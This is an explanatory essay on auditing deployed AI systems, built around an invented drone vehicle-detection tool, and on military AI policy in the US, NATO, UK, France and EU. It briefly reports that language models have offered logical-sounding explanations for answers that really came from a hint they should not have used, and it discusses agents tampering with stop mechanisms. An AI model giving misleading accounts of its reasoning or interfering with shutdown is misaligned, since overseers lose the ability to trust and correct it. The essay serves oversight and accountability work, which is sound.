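# Auditing AI systems to keep them under control after deployment, with special attention to military systems

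## What auditing, auditability and control mean for an AI system

An audit of an AI system is a systematic, independent examination of evidence about the system against stated criteria. The evidence may be test results, records of use, the software itself or interviews with the people who run it. The criteria may come from a law, a contract or the conditions of the system's approval. Auditors try to establish what the system did and whether it stayed within its limits, without relying on the word of its builders or operators. The practice comes from finance and is still new in AI. Armed forces now use AI to sort intelligence, suggest targets, steer weapons and search their own paperwork, and auditors of these systems must deal with secrecy and combat as well as the usual difficulties of auditing software.

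Take an invented tool, with invented numbers, that looks for military vehicles in drone imagery. It makes 200 recommendations a day, each one a box around something in a picture with the label "possible military vehicle", and an analyst accepts or rejects each of them. The defence ministry approved the tool for open terrain at a 5% error rate, meaning that of every hundred things it flags, five are something else: a tractor, say, or a farm shed. So even a day on which the tool works exactly as approved brings about ten wrong recommendations, which the analyst is there to catch. (The 5% leaves out vehicles that the tool misses altogether. Nobody learns of those without searching the imagery again.)

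### Audit and auditability

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit in much the same way, as an independent evaluation of evidence against standards that exist beforehand. Without such standards, an auditor has only opinions about the tool. A criterion must be specific enough to test, such as "at most 5% wrong in open terrain" rather than "accurate enough". Independence is more a matter of degree. An inspectorate inside the defence ministry is independent of the contractor and of the unit that flies the drones, but not of the ministry. How much that matters depends on who the audit has to convince. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders tend not to find an organisation's internal audits credible, partly because the organisation rarely shares the results.

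Auditability is the set of features of a system and its organisation that make a reliable audit possible. These features must be in place before the audit begins. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three possible results when an auditor checks a rule against a record: the system complied, the system broke the rule, or the record cannot settle the matter. Suppose analysts must open the full-resolution image before they accept a flag. If the software does not record whether they opened it, the auditor cannot determine whether they followed the rule, however much else the software logs. Extensive logging therefore does not guarantee auditability, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that an auditor cannot tell from ordinary logs whether someone has altered them.

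Authors disagree about how much the word "audit" covers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses it only for examinations of the technology. It calls the wider exercise, which also examines the organisation, "assurance", partly because "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive. The wider sense is the useful one for the vehicle tool, because the tool's errors have effects through the analyst who uses it, and examining the software alone would miss much of what can go wrong.

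### Testing, monitoring, explanation and certification

Testing measures how a system performs on chosen cases, for example by running the vehicle tool on a set of labelled drone pictures and counting its mistakes. An auditor would use the result, but would also ask whether the pictures resemble the ground the drones now fly over, and whether the tested version is the one in the field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, uses "evaluation" for measuring properties, "verification" for confirming a specific claim, and "audit" for a systematic process that may draw on both.

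Monitoring is continuous and usually done by the operator. A dashboard might show the tool's daily flags rising from 200 to 320 within a week, but the cause could be a fault or an enemy column, and the increase alone does not settle whether the tool should stay in use. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) says that monitoring gives visibility, but that judging whether a deployment is still acceptable takes some further mechanism. Audits also need to be supplemented by monitoring, because their conclusions go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends combining periodic deep reviews with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

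An explanation gives a reason for an output. Suppose the tool shades the part of the picture that weighed most in its result, and the shading falls on a gun barrel. The analyst now has some idea why the flag appeared, but the shading doesn't establish whether a tank was really there or whether the analyst looked properly. Verma and colleagues therefore hold that an auditor can assess a system whether or not it is explainable, though explanations help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes reconstructing what an AI system did from understanding why. It also gives a reason to be cautious about explanations: language models have offered a logical argument for an answer that actually came from a hint they should not have used.

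Certification ends in a formal declaration that a system meets a standard. Under the European Union's AI Act, as Verma and colleagues describe it, high-risk systems need a conformity assessment before they go on the market, in some cases by an outside organisation known as a notified body. The Act exempts systems exclusively for military use. An audit can supply evidence for a certificate, and a later audit can show that updates have since replaced the version that was certified.

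### Control

Control is the ability of responsible people to set a system's limits, see whether it stays within them, and correct or stop it. For the vehicle tool, this means the ministry can confine it to open terrain, a supervisor can see where it is running, and someone has the authority and technical means to switch it off. The Singapore Consensus asks for more for AI agents, which are programs that take actions rather than only produce answers. Operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse what an agent does, and the agent should be unable to tamper with those mechanisms. Reversal is the hardest of these in a military setting because nobody can undo a strike, even if an analyst withdraws the recommendation that led to it.

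Auditing mainly helps people see what a system is doing, so a system can be auditable and still out of control. Suppose the vehicle tool keeps perfect records, and auditors find from them that three units have been using it over towns. If no one who reads the finding can order the units to stop, they will carry on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that detection without usable authority to intervene may leave the hazard unchanged.

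Conversely, a commander may be able to shut the tool down in a second while the tool keeps no record of what it flagged last week. Two research systems, AgentSpec and AGrail, come close to this. They check an agent's actions against safety rules while it runs, but Nian and colleagues found that neither keeps a durable record for later checking. Blocking an action protects people at the time, but it does not allow anyone to show afterwards that the right actions, and only those, went through.

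### What people decide at each stage of the lifecycle

A system's lifecycle runs from the decision to acquire it to its retirement. Lists of the stages differ in detail. Dstl's *What do we mean by "across the entire lifecycle"?*, a training page from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, has planning, development, deployment, monitoring and decommissioning. A somewhat finer division shows better where the decisions fall that an auditor will later have to examine:

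- Acquisition. The ministry settles whether it wants such a tool at all, what it is for and who will answer for it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) adds questions that buyers should face at this point: who monitors the system after delivery, what evidence should trigger retraining, and how a changed model gets its new authorisation.
- Design. Engineers choose the training data and the operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which they build the system. Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, count the environment, region, data sources, users and tasks among these conditions, and want a system to warn its user, or decline to answer, when an input looks unlike its training data. Designers also decide what the system records.
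- Testing and approval. Someone with authority accepts 5% for open terrain and leaves out forests and towns. The configuration, the measured performance and the conditions of use together make up the baseline.
- Fielding. Commanders decide which units get the tool, which drones feed it, how much training the analysts receive and where an accepted flag goes next.
- Use. The decisions become small and numerous, 200 a day of accept or reject, with now and then a larger one about whether to report a bad run or suspend the tool.
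- Updates. The contractor retrains the model on pictures of snow. Is it still the approved system? Someone has to rule on that, and the ruling determines whether the old test results still count.
- Retirement. The ministry chooses when to withdraw the tool and what to keep. The Singapore Consensus, whose guidance on agents does not yet cover this stage, puts the preservation of audit evidence among the tasks for future work. An inquiry may well begin after the tool has gone.

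Engineers tend to treat these stages as a sequence. Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues point out in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* that lawyers, ethicists and political scientists often use "lifecycle" to mean a continuing interaction between the technology, the institutions around it and the people who use it, in which responsibility never belongs to one stage alone. An auditor can use the sequence to work out where to look for a document, but the second meaning is a better guide to problems that no single stage produces.

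### Ethical concerns that appear once a system is in use

Four such problems matter most for auditing. Uncritical approval usually appears first. An analyst who has seen the tool be right nineteen times out of twenty may stop looking closely, an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A unit may also use a tool beyond its approved purpose, for example by running one approved for open terrain over villages because it is short of analysts. Responsibility can become unclear, since the contractor, the approving official, the analyst and the commander can each point to another's decision. Finally, harm may go without remedy. A farmer whose tractor the tool mistook for a military vehicle may never learn that software played a part in the strike, or whom to ask for redress.

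Testing before fielding cannot settle these matters. Nian and colleagues observe that before deployment one can inspect code and configuration but not behaviour that has yet to happen. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) holds that pre-deployment tests catch some classes of failure but cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave in a complex social setting. Testers can and should measure automation bias by planting false flags and counting how many the analysts let through. But analysts in a trial are fresh and know that someone is watching, so the result is weak evidence of how they will perform after six months of night shifts.

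Evidence from civilian users of AI agents suggests that the change over time is real but not simple. The Singapore Consensus cites two developers, Anthropic and Perplexity, who both identify approval fatigue as a weakness, in which people who face many confirmation prompts begin to approve without scrutiny. It also cites Anthropic's measurements of agents in use, which found that experienced users approved automatically more often but also interrupted more often. It is unknown whether military analysts would do the same, and testing the software could not settle the question.

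Nobody tests for misuse that nobody has yet proposed. A performance test also cannot measure responsibility or remedy, because these are not properties of the software. They depend on what the organisation does after an error and on whether its records allow anyone to link the outcome to the configuration and decisions behind it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the ability to make this link traceability. The setting changes too, and in war an opponent changes it on purpose. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) concludes that without strong governance, a military system that was ready at deployment can later become "un-ready".

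### Kinds of military system

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another. Methods for auditing one kind often don't carry over either, because different kinds of system leave different evidence to examine.

A decision-support system, such as the vehicle tool, informs or recommends and leaves the formal decision to a person. An auditor can compare what the tool recommended, what the analyst did and what was actually on the ground, provided that evidence of each survives. The comparison gets harder as the output gets vaguer. Whether a tank stood in a field has a definite answer. Lavender, an Israeli system known mainly through journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts, instead ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Wood and colleagues list phone patterns, social media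 connections and frequent changes of residence among its inputs. There may be no independent fact against which to check many of its scores.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The vehicle tool would become part of such a system if it were connected to a munition without an analyst in between. An auditor would then have no human decision on each target to examine, and would have to look instead at the decisions of the people who set the target types and the area and who ordered the launch. It may also be harder to find out what the machine did. Wood and colleagues describe Ukrainian modules that guide a drone over the last stretch when jamming cuts its link to the operator, and losing the link presumably also stops the drone from sending back its record. Even with a full record, a human reviewer may be able to make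 little sense of the joint behaviour of a swarm, in which many drones act together.

Language-model agents carry out a task in steps, calling other software as they go, so an auditor needs a record of the whole sequence. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that drafts an email, has it blocked by a policy check, rewords it and gets human approval on the second attempt. A record of only the final email would not show that the first draft was blocked. A separate question is whether the agent interprets orders as its operator intended. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a governance proposal for military agents, calls for operators to write representative instructions, such as abort commands, and test how the agent interprets each one before deployment, including in contexts that an adversary has manipulated.

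Administrative tools are often the easiest to audit. GAMECHANGER searches the US Defense Department's policy documents, and a reviewer can check its answers against those documents. Even so, small errors can matter, since a language model that replaces a legal term with a near-synonym may change what a rule permits. Software that predicts when equipment needs maintenance has a less obvious weakness, which Wood and colleagues call survivor bias. When an aircraft is lost in a catastrophic failure, its data is often lost too, so the records used to train the model include few of the worst failures. An auditor who tests the model against the same records will miss those failures too.

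## How auditing helps keep a system under control

An audit changes what happens in the field only if people complete five steps: record what the system did, detect that it went outside a limit, attribute the breach to a cause, decide what to do, and correct the system or the way a unit uses it. Auditors do most of their work on detection and attribution. They depend on engineers and operators for the records, and on commanders and officials for the decision and the correction.

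### The five links

Suppose a unit that uses the vehicle tool moves from an open plain into a valley of orchards and farmyards, and the tool's error rate rises from 5% to 12%. The tool still makes 200 recommendations a day, but 24 are now wrong instead of 10.

If the unit has recorded only the number of recommendations, nobody can see the change, because that number is 200 both before and after. An auditor needs records of what was actually on the ground for at least a sample of cases. The analysts' rejections alone would be a poor guide, because analysts who have stopped looking closely may reject no more flags in the valley than they did on the plain.

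Detection requires someone to compare those records with the 5% in the approval. This step is easy to neglect because a ministry can log everything for months, and truthfully say so, while nobody reads the logs.

A rate of 12% could then be due to the orchards, a new camera on the drones, a software update that arrived the same week, or enemy decoys. Each needs a different remedy, and a contractor who retrains the model on orchards when the camera was the cause loses weeks without fixing the problem. The auditor also has to find out who let the unit use the tool on terrain it had not been approved for.

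Someone with authority must then decide whether to suspend the tool, add analysts, or accept the 12% for a while. Accepting it may be defensible, because without the tool the unit would have no warning of vehicles at all. If no one decides, the 12% continues without anyone having taken responsibility for it.

Finally, the order has to take effect. A unit with poor communications may keep running the old version for weeks after the ministry has closed the case, so auditors have to check new records to see whether the error rate fell.

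If any link breaks, the valley is left with a 12% error rate, so the chain is less reliable than any single link. For illustration, if each of the five links holds nine times in ten and they fail independently, the chain ends in a correction about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Perfect logging would raise that only to 66%. If half of all findings never reach a person who will act on them, no improvement elsewhere can raise the figure above 50%.

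### What delay costs

Even a chain that holds takes time, and the tool goes on making 14 extra errors a day while it does. The terrain may change at any point between two audits, so on average the fault waits for half the interval between them. The cost is therefore:

extra errors = 14 × (half the interval between checks + days to analyse and fix)

With an audit every quarter, the average wait is about 45 days. If analysis and repair take another 15 days, the system makes 840 extra errors over the 60 days. With a weekly check and a three-day fix, the total falls to 6.5 days and 91 extra errors. The two middle rows of the table below change one factor at a time, and the last column assumes that the terrain changed the day after a check.

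| Schedule | Average wait | Analysis and fix | Extra errors, average | Extra errors, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly audit | 45 days | 15 days | 840 | about 1,470 |
| Quarterly audit, quick fix | 45 days | 3 days | 672 | about 1,300 |
| Weekly check, slow fix | 3.5 days | 15 days | 259 | about 310 |
| Weekly check, quick fix | 3.5 days | 3 days | 91 | about 140 |

Under the quarterly schedule, most of the delay is spent waiting for the next check, so a faster repair prevents only a fifth of the errors. Repair time matters most once the checks are weekly. Three days is hardly enough to retrain a model, but it is enough to stop units from using the tool in the valley, so a quick fix will usually be a restriction on use, and engineers will correct the model later.

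If analysts catch nine in ten of these errors, about 84 extra wrong flags go forward under the quarterly audit and about nine under the weekly check.

How quickly a fault must be corrected depends on how much harm the people responsible will accept, which they should decide before fielding the system. Suppose the ministry will accept 100 extra errors from any one fault. At 14 a day, the fault must be corrected within about a week. The weekly check with a quick fix meets that limit on average, though not in the worst case, and the quarterly audit exceeds it eightfold. The length of the operation also matters. If the unit leaves the valley after three weeks, the correction from a quarterly audit comes, on average, more than a month after the last flag there.

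Auditing is too slow to control a particular use of a system if the harm exceeds the acceptable amount, or the use ends, before a correction can take effect. No audit schedule is fast enough for a weapon that selects and strikes a target within seconds. Control over that strike has to come from limits that people set before launch, or from someone who can still call it off.

### Correction, deterrence and the next approval

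An audit that comes too late to help the valley may still be worth having, because it may deter misuse. A commander who is short of analysts and tempted to run the tool over villages may hold back if the log records where the drones flew and an auditor will read it. Even a slow audit can deter people, provided they expect someone to discover the misuse and consequences to follow. However strict the inspectorate is, deterrence cannot prevent unintended faults, such as the higher error rate that the orchards cause. Its effect is also hard to measure, because nobody can count misuse that never happened.

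The third effect is on the next approval. If an audit finds that the tool fails among orchards, the ministry can write that finding into the conditions for the tool's successor, or into the contract for the next batch of training pictures. For this purpose, a careful answer after six months is more useful than a rough one after six days. A ministry that wants all three effects probably needs two kinds of audit, a quick, narrow one for correction and a slower, deeper one for learning.

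### Tracking and tracing

Control requires more than quick correction, because a person with a finger on the button can still influence very little of what matters. Campaigners and many governments in the debate over autonomous weapons have therefore asked for "meaningful human control", the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so morally responsible for them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observed that policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant, and proposed two conditions that any system under such control must meet.

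Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin with a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon system as part of the process by which people act, and adapt both requirements to it.

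The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Its output must change when those facts change, so that it would report children at a target only if they were present. A run of good results cannot establish this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake by detecting snow in the background, and so would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

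The vehicle tool may have learned something similar, such as to detect churned earth, which only military vehicles left on the plain but every tractor leaves in the valley. Field records show an auditor where the good results stopped, but they cover only what happened. The auditor therefore also needs tests that change one thing at a time, such as the same field with the vehicle removed, or a tractor on churned earth. No system would pass every conceivable variation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability, and the approved 5% is one such threshold.

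An auditor must also know whose reasons to check the system against. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave this open, and allow that the reasons may be a designer's or a legislator's as well as the operator's. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses a distinction between reasons close to an action and more distant ones, and warns that a system can track the close ones perfectly while failing to track the distant ones. The tool may draw a box around every likely vehicle, as the analyst wants at that moment, while its output contributes to strikes on farms that the ministry means to spare. An audit of the error rate alone would check the tool only against the analyst's reason.

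A harder dispute is whether a system can be under meaningful control when it serves bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is culpable because of that control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports the opposing argument that only the reasons people ought to act on count, so a system that merely serves whatever reasons its user has is not under meaningful control. Auditors need not settle this dispute, but they do need to include the law of armed conflict in their criteria, because a check that the weapon did what its commander wanted would pass the unlawful attack.

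The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be able to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without any ill will. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the machine can do. This creates a responsibility gap even if people have signed off at every step.

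A signature therefore shows an auditor little more than who approved the tool, just as a training record shows who attended the course. The auditor would learn more by asking the commander how often the tool is wrong among orchards and comparing the answer with the test results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also cite a list by the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon of what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous weapon. It includes whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether the general's staff could deactivate the weapon at once. An auditor could ask a commander both questions. Research on partly automated cars offers a model for combining such answers with records. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares measurements of drivers' behaviour with questionnaires about how much control they felt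 they had.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent harm, not just someone to blame afterwards. An auditor therefore supports tracing more by questioning commanders before anything has gone wrong than by reconstructing an accident. They add that designers must not make it unduly difficult for users to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that a system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to reasons. Read literally, that wording makes auditability part of control, because a system that tracked the right reasons in a way nobody could check would not meet the condition. Both conditions are still too general to serve as a checklist. *Meaningful human control* (2021) calls them high-level design requirements and notes that nobody had yet described the general properties of a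 system that would put them into practice.

### The case for auditing

Outsiders can rarely tell whether the builder of an AI system lives up to its stated principles. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed that developers should instead make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can support or undermine. They compare this with air travel, where passengers rely on technology, law and institutions, and would be foolish to rely on the manufacturer's publicity. They recommend work on how to organise and fund third-party auditing, and standards for audit trails in safety-critical uses. They also expect developers to feel less pressure to cut corners if others can check their claims.

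The case for auditing as a way to correct faults is at least as strong for military tools. When a tool is used in conditions its testers did not foresee, the people best placed to notice problems may have reasons not to look for them, because a unit short of analysts wants to keep its tool and a contractor wants to keep its contract. The ministry therefore needs auditors from outside both to look on its behalf. Their findings are also its best evidence of how such tools fail in use, which it will need when a contractor offers the next one.

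Brundage and colleagues write that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that governments and standards bodies are still needed to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

### Three objections

A first objection to auditing is that it comes after the harm, and much of the harm in war is irreversible. This is true for the first farmer killed because the tool mistakes his tractor for a military vehicle. But the same fault produces 14 extra errors every day, and analysts catch most of them before anyone fires. Auditors can count these harmless errors and may find the fault before it kills anyone. This requires a series of errors to learn from, so it helps little with a weapon that a state uses only once or twice, or with one whose first mistake could start a war.

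The second objection is that auditing can turn into ritual. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the best-known version of this criticism. His 1997 book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits joined financial ones. He asked what it means for a society to invest so heavily in checking. Power later extended the criticism to risk management. According to a summary for REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, he argued that the demand for auditable risk systems had led to box-ticking, and that easily audited risks got more attention than complex ones. The financial crisis made this weakness more apparent, because the focus on individual firms had left out the risks that arise from connections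 between them.

This could happen to the vehicle tool. Auditors can easily check training certificates and whether logs are complete, but it is much harder to establish whether analysts really look at the pictures and how many vehicles the tool never flagged. A unit could score full marks for its certificates and logs while its error rate was 12%.

*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) takes up three criticisms of Power's thesis: that he drew too heavily on Britain, that he tended to choose cases in which the effect he wanted to explain was already present, and that he offered no theory of the mechanism behind it. If these criticisms are right, audits can become rituals but don't have to. A better response is to design audits to prevent this. Auditors can re-examine a sample of the pictures themselves, and the ministry can occasionally plant a known fault to see whether they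 find it. It can also ask when an audit last changed how anyone used the tool. Collecting more data will not be enough. *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (Power, 2022) suggests that digitisation is blurring the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance. A log of every analyst's clicks could well end up being used to watch analysts while nobody checks the tool.

The third and strongest objection is that the decisive control lies in earlier choices, including whether to build the system at all. Auditors take the tool and its purpose as given, and a clean result may lend respectability to something that nobody should have bought. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves want ethics to shape technology in the design phase, where it can still make a difference. They point out that giving a car a separate lane can keep it under control even if it cannot deal safely with cyclists,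 and a ministry could likewise confine the vehicle tool to ground without farms. On weapons, they report that Roorda thinks commanders can keep enough control by following a proper targeting procedure before launch, while Asaro thinks a person must make a decision close in time to each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but they doubt that present procedures suffice, because commanders may not understand the machines well enough to apply them.

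An advocate of auditing can accept much of this. Early choices limit what can happen later and determine whether there will be any records to audit. But they rest on predictions, for instance that the unit will stay on the plain, and someone has to check whether those predictions hold. Each decision to renew, extend or replace a system is also an early choice about the next one, and auditing the current system gives the ministry better evidence for that choice. This reply does not answer people who think it wrong in principle to let a machine decide to kill. They would object however low the error rate was, and their argument should be considered before the ministry acquires a system.

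### "Controlled" AI in French policy

In 2019 the French defence ministry also looked for control mainly in the early stages. In her speech *Intelligence artificielle et défense*, Parly (2019), then armed forces minister, named three principles for military AI: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the permanent responsibility of command. She said human control required people to define and validate a weapon's rules of operation, use and engagement, and to exercise sufficient control over it once deployed. She ruled out giving life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. She used the word *maîtrisé*, which can mean both "controlled" and "mastered", mostly about engineering. The ministry's procurement agency was writing a guide to the "controlled development" of AI systems, and she wanted risks to be assessed and mastered from the design stage, including manipulated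 training data, remote hacking, and systems that a piece of sticky tape could disrupt.

She announced two measures to uphold the three principles, a stricter legal review of new weapons and a standing ethics committee. Neither the principles nor the measures include auditing, but the ministry's wider AI policy of the same year called it indispensable, for critical applications such as weapons, to be able to audit and modify the algorithms and any training data. The ministry's reason was sovereignty, as it was concerned about relying on foreign technology that France had not mastered. Auditing in this sense means looking inside a product. For systems already in service, the policy provided for monitoring according to risk, which falls short of an independent examination of how units had used them. Sovereignty has remained a concern, and the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Opinion on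 the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025) records that the ministry set up an AI agency in May 2024 to guarantee "sovereign control" over the technology.

The French demand for the power to modify systems concerns the last step, repair. Auditors of a foreign product that the ministry cannot modify might trace the errors in the valley to the model itself. The ministry could then withdraw the tool, but it would have to wait for the supplier to repair it.

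## Setting the terms of the audit before fielding

Before a unit receives the vehicle tool, the ministry should decide which requirements an auditor will check, which version and conditions of use count as approved, who will do the audit, and what the auditor may see. If it waits until something goes wrong, everyone will know which answers suit them. The contractor will already have been paid and will have little reason to hand over its test data, and the unit in the valley will be able to say truthfully that nobody told it whether an orchard counts as open terrain.

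### What the official texts require

Most ministries start from published principles. The US Defense Department adopted five in February 2020, two of which directly concern auditing. To be "traceable", a system needs methods, data sources and documentation that the relevant staff can audit. To be "governable", it must allow people to disengage or deactivate it when it behaves in unintended ways. NATO adopted close equivalents of both in 2021, as did the more than fifty states that endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Under the declaration, documentation should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". A state can comply with that wording without giving access to any outsider, including its parliament's auditor, who is not defence personnel.

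The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is more specific but narrower, since it covers only weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request instructions. If its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, it must go through testing again.

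The directive defines an autonomous weapon system by its function rather than its physical form. States have not agreed on an international definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that people still take the American definition to mean the drone or the munition, and argues that it should extend to software that picks targets and directs the weapons. The vehicle tool falls outside the directive's definition because it leaves the decision to an analyst, even though its errors can lead to a strike.

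Britain's defence ministry published JSP 936, which covers AI across defence, in November 2024. Each part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer to answer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks. The French defence ethics committee, which gave its opinion on AI in January 2025, can only advise the minister.

The US military AI strategy of January 2026 is mostly about speed. In it, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" force and ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Hegseth also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, so an audit criterion based only on internal policy may be dropped to meet a deadline.

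### Which of them bind

None of these texts is a statute or a treaty, the only instruments that bind a defence ministry in a way it cannot undo by itself. Some are orders that staff must obey until a superior changes them. Others are promises between governments, and others are advice.

| Text | Force | Status in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles (2020) | Department policy, without the detail of an instruction | No public withdrawal |
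| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binds the department; a deputy secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases | Apparently still in force, with a rewrite overdue |
| US military AI strategy (2026) | Binds the department | In force |
| NATO principles (2021) | Political commitment by the allies | NATO kept them when it revised its strategy in 2024 |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Binds ministry staff, and suppliers only through their contracts | No known replacement |
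| French ethics committee's opinion (2025) | Advice to the minister | Unchanged, as advice |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Political commitment, not legally binding | Still stands; current US support is unclear |

The American entries are the least settled. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed a review for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. She said of a 2021 memo that built on the ethical principles that "it's not a department instruction", though the department had signalled that staff should follow it. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI.

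In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the department 90 days from 5 June to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have come out since. Trump also rescinded his predecessor's memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, so audit criteria should no longer be based on them. His own memorandum expressly creates no right enforceable against the government, so the farmer whose tractor the tool mistook for a tank could not rely on it in court.

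A ministry does better to copy the requirement itself into its audit criteria, with the date, than to cite "Directive 3000.09 as amended", because the directive may change every year and the standard can then change halfway through an audit. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has been largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders who know the rule may still be unable to find out whether a given weapon ever went through the review.

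### What civilian law in Europe requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties, whereas the military texts mostly state aims. A high-risk system under the Act must record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and both its provider and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs for at least six months. The provider must also monitor the system after sale under a written plan and report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days. The authorities can demand documentation and, under certain conditions, source code.

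None of these duties applies yet. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

The Act exempts military, defence and national security systems only while people use them exclusively for those purposes. If a civilian agency borrowed the vehicle tool to look for illegal logging, that use would come under the Act, though it might not count as high-risk. A ministry can still copy the Act's duties into its own rules for military use, and probably should, but with a longer period for keeping logs. Six months is too short for a tool that contributes to strikes, because an inquiry may begin years later.

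### Turning "governable" into a criterion

As it stands, hardly any system could fail an audit for being ungovernable, because it can always be turned off somehow, even if only by cutting the power. Trump's memorandum defines a related term, "controllability", as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". That is close to what control means for an auditor, but it doesn't include a number either. The ministry has to specify how fast the tool must stop, on whose order, and what happens when the network is down.

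A criterion for the vehicle tool might read: when an authorised supervisor orders the tool off, every connected workstation stops showing new flags within 60 seconds, and a workstation that has lost its connection stops by itself within 10 minutes. At 200 flags a day, spread evenly, the whole tool produces only one or two flags in 10 minutes, and the ministry may reasonably decide that analysts can cope with those.

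The ministry then tests the shutdown order by disconnecting a few workstations, ordering the tool off at moments the unit does not expect, and timing how long the tool takes to stop. A few successes prove little, because a tool that failed to shut down one time in twenty would still pass ten trials in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The ministry needs 59 successes without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the tool shuts down at least 95% of the time when ordered, and that claim covers only conditions like those of the trials.

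Finally, the auditor needs a record that proves compliance in the field. It must show who gave the order, when they gave it, and when each workstation displayed its last flag. These times must come from clocks that neither the unit nor the contractor can reset.

An enemy who could switch the tool off would blind the unit, so the testers should also try to switch it off without authority, and they should fail. The 60-second criterion would be useless for a munition that dives on its target in the last eight seconds. For such a munition, the criterion has to state how long before impact an operator can still call it off, and the commander has to know that figure before launch.

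This covers only half of "governable". The American principle also requires the ability to detect unintended consequences, which needs its own criterion, such as a measured error rate above which the unit must suspend the tool. GAO's 2021 AI accountability framework is useful here. It sets out practices, questions and audit procedures for governance, data, performance and monitoring. Under monitoring, an agency should decide in advance how much drift (change in the data or in the model's performance) it will accept, and under what conditions it may extend a system to new uses. If the ministry had set conditions for new uses, the move into the valley would have needed someone's approval. The framework is not binding, but agencies can use it to see what GAO's auditors are likely to ask.

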